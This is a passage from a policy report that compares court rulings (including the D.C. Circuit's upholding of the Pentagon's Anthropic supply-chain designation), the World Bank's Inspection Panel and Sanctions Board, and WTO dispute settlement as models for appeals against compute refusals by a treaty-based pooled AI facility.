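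The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, in the majority's view, the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest both. The majority held that a procedure after the exclusion was enough because the government needed to act quickly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges cited the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

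The department had also skipped steps that the statute required before a designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority called this a harmless error. Anthropic did get a reply to its request for reconsideration, but only about three months after the designation, judging by the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

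This is in tension with the Hesai decision, which other judges of the same court had issued five weeks earlier. One can reconcile the two, since Hesai had been on the list for months and nobody had shown any urgency. Their treatment of harmless error is harder to reconcile, although Anthropic's case concerned the statute's procedures and Hesai's concerned the Constitution. As in *Kadi*, one surviving reason was enough to uphold the designation. The majority relied on a different ground from the one Anthropic had disproved, reasoning that Anthropic could build restrictions into Claude during training, before the department received it. It could therefore say that an earlier reply would not have mattered.

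The standard of review also mattered. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because of national security. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute covered only hostile or deceptive conduct. Her dissent dealt only with that question, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. She therefore gave no separate view on due process.

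On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues, among other things, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. There was no sign of a decision by late November. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. The California court has issued a permanent injunction against the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

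The argument about urgency is probably the most useful part for a pooled facility. Freezing money or removing software from a military system can be urgent, because delay leaves the danger in place. But a refused workload has not started, and the facility can keep the protein model off its machines for another two weeks while the researcher replies. It would therefore rarely be justified in deciding before it gives its reasons.

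### What the applicant stands to lose

American judges decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing three things: the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. In the invented figures for the facility's screen, up to 73% of refusals were mistaken, so the second factor would strongly favour an applicant. But judges weigh these factors only if the person has a liberty or property interest that the Constitution protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university had declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract, and the Supreme Court held that a property interest in a benefit requires a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, not just a need or desire for it.

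European courts also require less disclosure when less is at stake. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer claimed discrimination after he lost his security clearance because police had arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation. The UK Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a gist of the secret evidence, because his liberty was not at stake and a special advocate could protect his interests. In *Regner v Czech Republic* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights narrowly accepted that a defence official could lose his clearance over an intelligence report he never saw. It relied on the Czech judges' power to read the whole file and overturn the decision.

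| What was at stake | Cases | Least the person should have received | Compute applicant in the nearest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | *A*, *AF* | A gist of the allegations | None |
| Right to live in a country | *ZZ* | The essence of the grounds | A state that the treaty promises access |
| Property | *Kadi*, *Ralls* | Specific reasons (*Kadi*) or the unclassified evidence (*Ralls*) | A user whose allocated time the facility cancels |
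| Reputation and eligibility for contracts | *Hesai* | The unclassified evidence | A laboratory that the facility publicly bars |
| Security clearance | *Tariq*, *Regner* | No fixed minimum, if judges could read the secret file | An applicant refused over a confidential suspicion |

The fourth column is inference, and an ordinary applicant might rank below everyone in the table, since most of these people lost something they already had. The English case *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978) fits the ordinary applicant's position almost exactly. A man had repeatedly failed to get a boxing manager's licence and wanted to know why. The judge distinguished taking a licence away, which requires notice and a hearing, from refusing a new one. A new applicant was entitled to an honest decision without bias or caprice, but not to reasons.

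The English courts later became more generous to applicants. The Fayed brothers, who owned Harrods, applied for British citizenship, and the minister refused without explanation under a statute that exempted him from giving reasons. In 1996 the Court of Appeal held that he still had to tell them his concerns before deciding, so that they could respond, unless secrecy prevented it. Citizenship was at the minister's discretion, but a refusal could damage the brothers' reputation. This is probably the best precedent for the protein researcher, because it involves an applicant with no right to the benefit and requires an explanation before the decision, when it would be most useful.

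Under the American test in *Hesai*, a claim based on reputation requires an official label that both harms somebody's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as eligibility for government contracts. Garcia wrote that the disqualification itself counted, so Hesai did not have to name a contract it had lost. If the facility published a list of laboratories with military links and refused to consider their applications, a laboratory on that list could make a similar argument. A private letter refusing one job would not give the researcher that argument, because it harms no public reputation and leaves the researcher free to apply again. Confidentiality would therefore protect applicants from embarrassment but weaken their claim to a hearing.

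An applicant's nationality would also matter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that some foreign targets of a designation have no due process rights under the US Constitution, and it relied partly on Anthropic being a domestic company. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, by contrast, gives every person a right to be heard before an EU body takes an individual decision against them, and requires the body to give reasons. Neither the Constitution nor the Charter would bind an independent facility, but an applicant who received computing time through an EU programme might be able to use the Charter against that programme.

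The treaty's drafters could settle much of this with one sentence in the charter. If they write that the facility "may" admit a workload, access is at the facility's discretion. If they write that it "shall" admit any workload that meets stated conditions, an applicant who meets them has something close to an entitlement and can ask a reviewer to check. The researcher would still have to show that the protein model met the safety condition, which might be the only point in dispute. But the reviewer would have a standard to apply, and staff could not end the argument by saying that nobody has a right to the chips.

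## The World Bank Inspection Panel and Sanctions Board

A charter that promised access on stated conditions would still need someone to enforce it. National courts would probably turn away a refused applicant because of the facility's immunity. The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, has the same immunity and has set up its own complaint bodies. Its Inspection Panel examines complaints from people harmed by those projects, and its Sanctions Board hears firms and individuals that the Bank wants to exclude from its contracts.

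### What immunity leaves open

States grant immunity so that no single member's courts can control an organisation that belongs to all of them. A pooled facility would have an unusually good claim to immunity, because if an American or Chinese judge could order it to run a job, that judge's country would gain some control over the compute cap.

In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, the 1999 case about the European Space Agency's immunity, programmers whom outside firms had hired out to the agency wanted German courts to treat them as its employees. The European Court of Human Rights said that whether they had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights was a "material factor". It thought they had, because they could go to the agency's own appeals board or sue the firms that had hired them out.

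The court does not always require an alternative. In 2013 it accepted the UN's immunity from a claim by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, who had no other way to pursue the UN. The test also protects only people with an arguable legal right. If the charter provided that the facility "may" admit a workload, the protein researcher might not have such a right.

*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* arose from a $450 million loan by the IFC, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, towards a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Villagers complained that the plant had damaged their fishing, farmland and water. In 2013 the IFC's own watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), found that the IFC had not properly applied its environmental and social rules. The IFC disputed much of this, and in 2015 the villagers sued in Washington.

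The IFC claimed the almost complete immunity that foreign governments enjoyed in 1945, when Congress passed the relevant statute. In February 2019 the Supreme Court rejected this claim, seven to one, and held that international organisations have the same immunity that foreign governments have today. People can therefore sue them over commercial activities with a sufficient connection to the United States. The villagers still lost, because the lower courts held that their case was essentially about how a company had built and run a plant in India. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

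The Supreme Court also noted that an organisation's charter can specify a different level of immunity, and the drafters of a compute treaty would surely specify one. If they did not, and the facility had its headquarters in the United States, a refused applicant would have one advantage over the villagers, because the refusal would have happened there. The applicant would still need to show that the refusal was commercial. Selling time on chips is commercial, but refusing it under a security rule looks more like regulation, for which governments keep their immunity. The argument that a refusal resembles the denial of a licence would therefore support an applicant's claim to a fair procedure inside the facility but weaken a lawsuit against it.

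Two advocates for affected communities argue in a TriplePundit opinion article, *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), that development banks would have no legitimate claim to immunity without independent complaint bodies. The law does not go that far, at least in the United States, where *Jam* was decided on the wording of a statute. But the argument is probably about right as an explanation of why governments and the public tolerate the immunity.

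### How a complaint to the Inspection Panel proceeds

The Bank's Board created the Panel in 1993, after protests over projects such as the dams on India's Narmada river. Its three members serve a single five-year term and can never work for the World Bank Group afterwards. These rules protect them better than a consultancy contract protects the Ombudsperson. According to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), the Panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026. That is about six a year.

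Under the rules the World Bank (2025) adopted in March 2025, two or more people in the borrowing country can complain if they claim that the Bank seriously violated its own operational policies and that this has harmed them or probably will. They must first have raised the problem with the Bank's management. The two-person minimum would exclude the protein researcher unless a colleague signed too.

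| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Management gives evidence that it followed the rules, or admits a failure | 21 working days |
| Eligibility | The Panel checks the complaint and recommends whether to investigate | 21 working days |
| Authorisation | The Board of Executive Directors, who represent the member states, approves the investigation | Normal circulation period |
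| Offer of mediation | The complainants and the borrowing government decide whether to negotiate | 30 working days |
| Mediation, if both agree | A settlement closes the case | 1 year, plus 6 months if both agree |
| Investigation | The Panel interviews staff, reads the Bank's records and reports on compliance and harm | Set by the Panel |
| Action plan | Management proposes what to do about the findings | 6 weeks |

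Even without mediation, 72 working days can pass before an investigation starts, not counting the time the Board itself takes. On that timetable, an applicant seeking compute for a four-week run could wait more than 14 weeks for an investigation to begin.

If the Panel recommends an investigation, the Board must authorise it without judging the merits, and can discuss only technical points such as whether the complaint arrived in time. The Board has more freedom after the investigation, when it decides whether to approve management's plan. The Panel cannot order or recommend a remedy. It can tell the Board whether management properly consulted the complainants about the plan, but it may not comment on other aspects of the plan unless the Board later asks it to check how management carried it out.

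The Panel does a fairly pure form of compliance review. Suppose the facility's rules required two biologists to read every application with a possible biological hazard, and only one had read the protein researcher's. A reviewer like the Panel could detect the violation from the file without knowing any biology. But if both biologists had read the application and misunderstood it, the reviewer would find that the staff had followed the rules, and the refusal would stand.

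The Panel's definition of harm would also be a problem for the researcher. It compares the complainants' situation with what it would have been without the project, and the rules exclude "unfulfilled expectations" that leave nobody worse off than that. A researcher who is refused chips has an unfulfilled expectation, but whether the refusal leaves them worse off depends on the baseline. They have lost nothing compared with a world that has a cap and no facility, but they have lost the freedom to rent 500 chips for a month compared with a world without the cap. A facility that borrowed the rule would have to choose a baseline, and only the second would let most refused applicants complain.

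The arrangements for reading the report are more helpful. After the Panel sends its report to the Board, complainants who sign a confidentiality agreement can read the whole text at the Bank's local office for two consecutive working days, but they cannot copy or photograph it. They read it while management is still working on its plan, so they can discuss the plan knowing what the Panel found. A similar reading room might suit a health laboratory that needs to see a sensitive but unclassified file. It would be less useful for a hazard analysis, because a biologist could remember the dangerous part.

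### From Ruaha to an action plan

In June 2023, villagers living near Ruaha National Park in Tanzania complained about REGROW, a $150 million project that the Bank was funding to improve parks and attract tourists. They said that the government's expansion of the park would force them off their land, and that rangers had killed and beaten people and seized their cattle. The Board authorised an investigation in November 2023.

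The Bank suspended payments in April 2024, before the case was over, and the government had the project cancelled that November. In April 2025, about 22 months after the complaint, the Bank published the Panel's findings, and the Board approved an action plan that offered support for livelihoods and access to legal advice. The Panel had found serious failures in how the Bank planned and supervised the project. In particular, it found that stronger park enforcement had made violent confrontations more likely and that staff had not dealt adequately with that risk.

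The complaint achieved a good deal, considering that the Panel could not order any of it. But the Panel investigates only the Bank, so it could not hold the rangers or the Tanzanian government responsible. A compute facility's reviewer might have the same problem with the health laboratory. The reviewer could find that staff had followed the rules for handling a government's warning, even though the warning was false.

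The Panel's findings do not always lead to redress. In Bolivia, the Panel linked harms from a road project to management's failure to follow its policies, but the affected communities report that they have received no redress, according to Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*. The Panel registered the complaint in January 2023, and management was still carrying out its plan in March 2026.

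### The changes of 2020

The Board had tried to address some of these weaknesses in 2020, after more than two years of argument. Edwards (2020) explained in *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff* that European and American directors mostly wanted a stronger system, while some borrowing countries, including India, reportedly resisted giving the Panel more power. Under the compromise, people could complain up to 15 months after a new project's loan closed, rather than only before it closed. The Board also created the Dispute Resolution Service, which runs the mediation, and allowed the Panel, with the Board's approval each time, to check how management carried out action plans in complex or risky cases.

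A new official, the Accountability Mechanism Secretary, led the mediators and took over some of the Panel's administration. David Hunter, a law professor, worried at the time that this official would interfere with the Panel's work through the Panel's budget and staff. In January 2025 the Board abolished the post and separated the two services again to make them more independent and effective, according to the World Bank Inspection Panel (2025). A compute facility might avoid a similar reversal by letting its reviewer control their own budget and staff from the start.

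### The merger of June 2026

On 8 June 2026 the World Bank Group's Boards approved a plan to combine the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into a single Independent Accountability Mechanism. The World Bank (2026) said this would make the process simpler and clearer for complainants and reduce fragmentation across the Group. The head of the new body will report to the Boards, not to management.

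Some evidence supported the Bank's reasons. In a draft report published in March (World Bank, 2026), a task force engaged by the Boards noted that people affected by a project often did not know which part of the Group had paid for it and had trouble telling the complaint bodies apart. The task force judged all three bodies broadly effective, but found the Panel's entry rules more complex and restrictive than those at comparable development banks. The Panel considered itself a "last resort" and feared a surge in cases if complainants no longer had to go to management first. The task force disagreed, partly because most comparable bodies do not have this requirement.

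Civil society groups were divided over the merger. Bank Information Center supported it because the existing system so often failed to provide a remedy, but wanted broad eligibility, the power to make recommendations and an open process for choosing the new leader. A policy director at Accountability Counsel, which helps communities bring complaints, doubted the need for a merger when the existing bodies generally worked well, according to the organisation's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*. Bretton Woods Project objected in *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) that the public saw the task force's final report only after the vote, and so could not check beforehand what had changed since the draft.

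The Boards promised that the new policy would follow the principle of non-regression, meaning that the merger should not weaken existing protections. This is hard to apply because the three bodies give different protections. The CAO's policy, for example, gives civil society representatives a role in choosing its head. In Eurodad's *CSOs call on the World Bank Group*, a coalition argues that the new body must meet at least that standard. On this reading, non-regression would mean adopting the most generous existing rule on every point, which the Boards have not said they will do.

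### The Cambodian loans

Two weeks after approving the merger, the directors overruled the CAO. The case began in 2022 with a complaint on behalf of 18 Cambodians who had borrowed from microfinance lenders that the IFC supported. They reported losing land and going hungry as they tried to repay. The CAO concluded that the IFC had broken its own sustainability policy when it vetted and supervised the lenders, and that this had harmed the borrowers.

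IFC management replied that the policy did not apply. *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2026) explains that management thought the policy covered what borrowers did with the money, while a separate set of principles covered how people received and repaid loans. The directors accepted this. In a statement of 24 June, the Board recognised "no policy noncompliance" but approved a special action plan for the 18 complainants, which the CAO would monitor (IFC, 2026). The CAO (2026) then announced that the Board had told it to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy.

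The CAO's head resigned the day after the Board's statement. Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) called the decision unprecedented and a "coup". That is strong language for what was formally a disagreement about the scope of a policy, and the complainants did get a plan. But the Board also stopped the CAO from looking at similar cases, which is hard to explain if it was ruling only on this one.

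Compliance review is vulnerable if the facility's governing states can decide afterwards what the admission rules mean, because they can then replace a finding that staff broke the rules with one that the rules did not apply. The CAO had no power comparable to that of the Ombudsperson, whose recommendations stand unless governments unite against them. The facility's charter should probably let the reviewer interpret the admission rules in a pending case and let the states change them only for later applicants.

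The Boards have not yet replaced the old arrangements, and all three bodies are to continue under their existing rules until the merger takes effect. CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026) opened the search for a permanent leader on 3 August. Dabang (2026) reported in *Nigeria’s Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office* that the Panel's chair has also been running the CAO since 2 August. The new policy was still in preparation at the start of October.

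### Whom the Panel does not hear

The Panel serves people who have had someone else's project imposed on them. A government that the Bank has refused a loan cannot use it. Losing bidders for contracts can't either, because the rules expressly exclude their complaints and leave them to Bank staff under separate procedures. An applicant denied compute is more like the government or the bidder than like the villagers near Ruaha.

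The World Bank gives losing bidders a limited but quick procedure. On larger contracts, its procurement rules generally require the borrower to tell losing bidders why their bids failed, then wait ten working days before signing with the winner. During that time, a losing bidder can ask for a fuller explanation and complain. A facility could similarly hold disputed chip time for two weeks before giving it to the next applicant. This would work well for refusals based on missing information or a lack of capacity. It would help less when staff consider an applicant dangerous, and the Bank has a different procedure for firms it does not trust.

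### The Sanctions Board

The World Bank debars (bans from its contracts) firms and individuals for fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction on projects it finances, and publishes their names. Under a 2010 agreement, four other development banks normally enforce any debarment longer than a year. A firm that builds roads or supplies hospitals in poor countries can lose most of its market as a result. An applicant refused pooled compute would be in a similar position if commercial sellers of compute had to honour the refusal.

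The Bank's investigators cannot debar anyone themselves. They send a written accusation with their evidence to the Suspension and Debarment Officer, who decides whether it is more likely than not that the misconduct took place. If the evidence is too weak, the case goes no further. Otherwise the officer sends the firm a notice containing the accusation, the evidence and a recommended penalty. The firm usually cannot win new contracts from then on, so it may lose months of business even if it is eventually cleared.

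The firm has 30 days to send the officer an explanation, which may lead the officer to reduce or withdraw the recommendation. It has 90 days from the notice to take the case to the Sanctions Board. If it does nothing, the recommended penalty takes effect, and most firms do not contest it.

The Sanctions Board, which consists of seven people from outside the Bank, provides independent merits review. It reads both sides' submissions, holds a hearing if either side asks for one, and decides the case afresh, without deferring to the officer. It can clear the firm or impose a lighter or heavier penalty, and its decision is final. The usual penalty is debarment with conditional release, under which a firm can return after a minimum period if it has met conditions such as setting up a compliance programme. A laboratory denied compute over an old military connection might reasonably ask for similar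 conditions under which it could become eligible.

The investigators must also hand over evidence that tends to clear the firm or reduce its blame. They can ask to withhold material if disclosure could endanger somebody or break a promise to a confidential source, and they can redact names that do not matter to the case. If the firm objects to a redaction, the Sanctions Board can read the original and decide. These exceptions rarely remove the core of a case, because most of the evidence is bids, invoices and certificates that the firm itself submitted. In the health laboratory's case, the secret material might be the only evidence, so the facility would still need a gist or a special advocate.

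The Sanctions Board has published its full decisions since 2012, so firms can see how it treated forged certificates or undisclosed agents in earlier cases. It has issued well over 100 decisions since 2007, or roughly six or more a year. The Panel and the Ombudsperson have similarly small caseloads. None of the three has handled anything close to the 22 appeals a year that a facility might receive.

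### Which body fits a refused applicant

The Sanctions Board is the better model for an individual refusal, mainly because it can change the result.

| | Inspection Panel | Sanctions Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes to it | Two or more people whom a project has harmed | A firm or person whom the Bank has accused |
| What it decides | Whether the Bank followed its own policies | Whether the misconduct happened, and the penalty |
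| What the person sees | The full report, after the investigation | The accusation and most of the evidence, at the start |
| Effect | Findings for the Board, which approves an action plan | A final decision |
| Protein researcher | Could win only if staff broke a rule | Could get the refusal reversed |

The two tiers would also be worth copying. In the invented example, the facility refused 67 applications, 49 of them by mistake. Suppose a separate officer checked each proposed refusal and overturned 40% of the mistaken ones and 5% of the correct ones. About 46 refusals would remain, and the share that were mistaken would fall from 73% to 63%. About 20 harmless applicants would get chips without having to appeal, but the facility would also admit about one more dangerous job.

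The Bank's standard of proof, "more likely than not", would not transfer so easily. It suits questions about the past, such as whether a company forged a certificate or whether the health laboratory tested samples for an army institute, though the Bank does not generally use this system against governments. But nobody has accused the protein researcher of anything. That dispute is about what someone might do with the model later, and even a very dangerous model may have only a small chance of causing a disaster. If staff had to show that misuse was more likely than not, they would have to approve almost every application. The Ombudsperson's "reasonable and credible" test would make refusal too easy, so the charter would need its own standard.

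A body like the Panel would still be useful. If the screen kept refusing protein researchers for the same bad reason, several of them could complain together, and a compliance review could find the faulty rule instead of correcting one refusal at a time. The body could also hear from people who are not applicants. The Panel's complainants are outsiders who object to something the Bank approved, and a facility could give the same right to scientists or neighbouring states who learn of an admitted workload and think the staff ignored the safety rules. The body might then catch some of the dangerous jobs that the screen missed.

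## WTO dispute settlement and the security exception

The World Bank's complaint bodies hear private people and firms. If a pooled facility refused the health laboratory, the laboratory's government might prefer to argue the case itself. The most developed system for disputes between governments is at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where any of the 166 members can take another to a panel of outside experts. Until 2019, the losing government could not block the result. Since then, the United States has kept the WTO's appeal body from working. It also denies that panels may review actions a government takes for its own security. A compute treaty that copied the WTO's procedure could inherit both problems.

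### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) requires a complaining government to first request consultations in writing, naming the measure and the legal basis for the complaint. If talks fail, the case goes to the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), a committee of all WTO members.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
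|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments negotiate in private | 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases |
| Request for a panel | The DSB sets up a panel unless all members agree not to | The second meeting that considers the request |
| Choice of panelists | The parties agree on three people, or the WTO's Director-General picks them | 20 days, then 10 |
| Panel | The panelists read submissions, hold hearings and report | Normally 6 months, at most 9 |
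| Appeal | Three members of the Appellate Body review the panel's law | 60 days, at most 90 |
| Adoption | The report becomes binding unless all members reject it | 60 days, or 30 after an appeal |
| Compliance | The losing government changes the measure | A "reasonable period", usually up to 15 months |
| Retaliation | The DSB lets the winner suspend trade promises to the loser unless all members object | 30 days after the compliance period, longer if the parties dispute the amount |

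At the WTO, consensus means that no member present objects. Before 1995, this rule let a losing government veto the ruling against it. The WTO's founders therefore introduced reverse consensus for setting up panels, adopting reports and authorising retaliation. These now go ahead unless every member objects, including the one that asked. A respondent can still block a panel once. The United States objected on 24 November 2026 to a panel on its extra duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, it will get its panel.

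Real cases usually overrun these limits. Ukraine brought a case against Russia in September 2016 and received the panel's report about 31 months later, in April 2019 (Baker McKenzie, 2019). Russia filed a complaint about the EU's carbon charge on imports in May 2025, and it reached a panel only in September 2026, according to Down To Earth's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*. Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, estimated that a full case with an appeal takes up to three years. Even in an urgent case, the protein researcher's government might have to wait nearly three weeks before requesting a panel.

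The governments in a dispute sometimes want a delay. A panel reported on Türkiye's restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles in July 2026, and Türkiye and China have since asked the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) to put off adopting the report until 17 December while they look for a settlement. Once the panel has reported, each side knows roughly what it would win or lose, which probably makes a deal easier.

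### What a private complainant gets

Only WTO members can bring a case. A company that loses sales to an illegal tariff has to persuade its government to act, and under the rules the government must first consider whether a case would be "fruitful". European companies can formally ask the European Commission to challenge a foreign trade barrier, and American companies can petition the US Trade Representative. Both offices must consider the request but can decline it. A company can also send a panel an unsolicited brief, which the panel may ignore.

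The protein researcher's ministry might agree that the refusal was wrong but stay silent because it wants the facility to approve a larger national project. The treaty could require ministries to answer such requests within a few days, though they could still say no.

The WTO presumes that a breach of its rules harms the complainant unless the respondent shows otherwise. This gives a government that sues one advantage over the villagers who complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel. The health laboratory's government, for example, would not have to prove what its scientists could have discovered with the chips.

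When a complaint succeeds, however, the panel recommends that the losing government bring its measure into line with the rules, and nobody repays what exporters lost in the meantime. The United States imposed special tariffs on steel in March 2002, lost the final appeal in November 2003 and lifted them the next month. It owed nothing for the 21 months it had collected them. In 2000 one panel did order an Australian company to repay a subsidy, but several governments criticised the ruling and later panels have not followed it.

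A researcher who won an appeal on these terms would get a new decision but would not recover the month they had missed. A facility could easily do better by giving applicants who win their appeals the next free place in the queue.

If the loser does not comply, the winner can retaliate up to the value of the continuing harm, usually by raising its own tariffs. Howse gives examples of how little this can achieve. The European Commission put up with retaliation for years over bananas and hormone-treated beef. Small economies buy too little from large ones for their tariffs to hurt. In a dispute about internet gambling, Antigua instead won the right to suspend American intellectual property rights, but never found a way to use it.

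Retaliation would be a much worse idea under a compute cap than at the WTO. A state wrongly refused compute could retaliate only by suspending its promises to admit inspectors and stay below the training threshold, which would make everyone less safe. The treaty should therefore probably exclude retaliation and rely on an order to run the refused job.

### Security under GATT Article XXI

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, contains a security exception. It lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It also lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to the arms trade and supplies for the military, or is taken in "time of war or other emergency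 in international relations" (list reprinted in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions*, 2025).

The argument is about how much of the clause the words "it considers" apply to. If they apply to all of it, the exception is self-judging, and a state that invokes it wins. If they apply only to the choice of action, a panel can check whether one of the three situations exists. No panel had to decide this for about 70 years. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* identifies the 2019 report in Ukraine's case as the first to address it.

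Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by the usual road and rail routes to Kazakhstan and other former Soviet republics. It invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel had no power to consider the matter further. The panel disagreed, concluding that the emergency clause is "not totally 'self-judging'" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2019). It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, or a serious crisis or instability in or around a state, and held that ordinary political and economic quarrels do not qualify. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly met this definition.

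The panel then left most of the remaining questions to Russia, which won the dispute. The third column below is an inference about how the same division might apply to a facility's refusal of the health laboratory.

| Question | How closely a WTO panel looks | Equivalent for the health laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Does one of the listed situations exist? | It decides for itself | Does the laboratory work for an army? |
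| Which security interests are essential? | It accepts the state's answer if given in good faith | What is the refusal meant to protect? |
| Could the action protect them? | It asks only whether the link is plausible | Could this laboratory's access do harm? |
| Was the action necessary? | It leaves this to the state | Would inspections have been enough? |

This kind of review would help the laboratory contest the military link, the point it most wants to dispute, because the reviewer would decide the facts. It would help the protein researcher less. The researcher's best argument is usually that a measure short of refusal would be enough, such as removing the toxin sequences or keeping the finished model inside the facility. That argument is about necessity, which a WTO panel does not review.

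The test has some force, and panels applied it against the United States in December 2022. In 2018 the United States had put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports were weakening industries its armed forces needed. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained. The panels accepted that the world had too much steelmaking capacity, but held that this was not an emergency in international relations, which had to be comparable in gravity to a war. Later that month another panel rejected a security defence of an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China".

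The United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs. Under presidents of both parties, it has argued that a government answers to its own voters for its security and that trade experts have no competence to second-guess it. It has made the same argument about AI hardware. When China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, the United States replied that the WTO could not resolve matters of national security.

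### The proposal of March 2026

On 20 March 2026, the United States asked the other WTO members to adopt its view as the official interpretation of the security exception. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* reproduces the text, under which each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed situations existed. If a member invoked the exception, the panel would note this in its report and do nothing more.

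The paper argues that security cases draw a trade organisation into political disputes it cannot settle, and that they are futile because no government will withdraw a measure it thinks essential to its security. The second argument is true of the United States, which did not withdraw its steel tariffs. But the panels had found no emergency behind those tariffs. Under the proposal, nobody could have made that finding, and Norway would have had to accept the United States' claim that Norwegian steel was a security matter.

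Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, argues that the proposal would give immunity to any measure a government describes in security terms. In practice, only countries with enough weight to sustain such a claim would benefit, so Naidu urges developing countries to oppose the proposal. Naidu also warns that it would not need every member's agreement, since three quarters of WTO members (125 of 166) can adopt an official interpretation. However, members hardly ever vote, so this danger may be more remote than it sounds.

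In December 2024, the United States paired a similar proposal with the idea that a member hurt by a security measure could bring a non-violation complaint. Such a complaint claims that a measure has taken away benefits the member could fairly expect, even if it breaks no rule. The measure would stay, but the two governments would have to work out compensation. The March text does not mention this idea, and IELP Blog asks whether the United States still supports it.

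Compensation is worth keeping as an option for a pooled compute facility. If a government would never let the health laboratory use the chips, whatever a reviewer found, the laboratory's state could still receive compute time for a different institution or a lower bill for its share of the costs. The laboratory would get nothing, and a rich facility might come to treat compensation as a fee for refusing anyone it wanted to. Still, a state that had given up its own clusters would get something in return.

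### Withheld evidence

WTO panels often need documents that a company or government wants to keep secret. To protect business secrets, they usually adopt procedures that let only named people who have promised not to disclose the material read it. In the disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, the panels added a stricter class of documents that approved readers could see only in secure rooms. Approved readers include the opposing government's lawyers, so the other side can test the evidence much better than a person who relies on a special advocate. A facility could use the same procedures to protect applicants' code and data, which may be very valuable to a competitor.

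If a government refuses to hand over evidence, the panel may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence would have hurt that government's case. The leading case is *Canada – Aircraft*, from 1999. Brazil accused Canada of subsidising exports of regional jets, and the panel asked Canada for details of a Canadian agency's loan for a sale to an American airline. Canada did not supply the details because it considered the panel's secrecy rules too weak. The panel found that Brazil had not proved its claim about the loan.

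On appeal, the Appellate Body held that members have a duty to answer a panel's requests for information and that panels can draw adverse inferences when they don't. It said it might well have drawn one here, but it left the panel's finding in place because whether to draw one was within the panel's discretion. Canada therefore won the point despite withholding the evidence, although it could not have counted on this.

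Security evidence is harder to handle because Article XXI lets a state withhold it entirely. In the transit case, Russia described the emergency in guarded terms. The panel didn't need more detail because the conflict was widely known, and UN resolutions and other countries' sanctions confirmed it. But no public record would support a confidential report that the health laboratory tests samples for an army.

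The evidence would also belong to someone other than the defendant. If a government gave the facility a tip and then refused to show the reviewer the evidence behind it, an adverse inference would count against the facility, which may never have seen that evidence either. That seems harsh on the facility, but drawing no inference would be harsher on the laboratory. The rule might also encourage staff to ask for the evidence before they act on a tip. It should apply to applicants too, so that a company could not complain if it hid part of its training data and the reviewer drew an adverse inference.

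### Appeals into the void

The Appellate Body is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. The DSB appoints them by ordinary consensus because the founders did not extend reverse consensus to appointments. From 2017 the United States blocked every replacement, and by December 2019 fewer than three members remained. The last member's term ended a year later.

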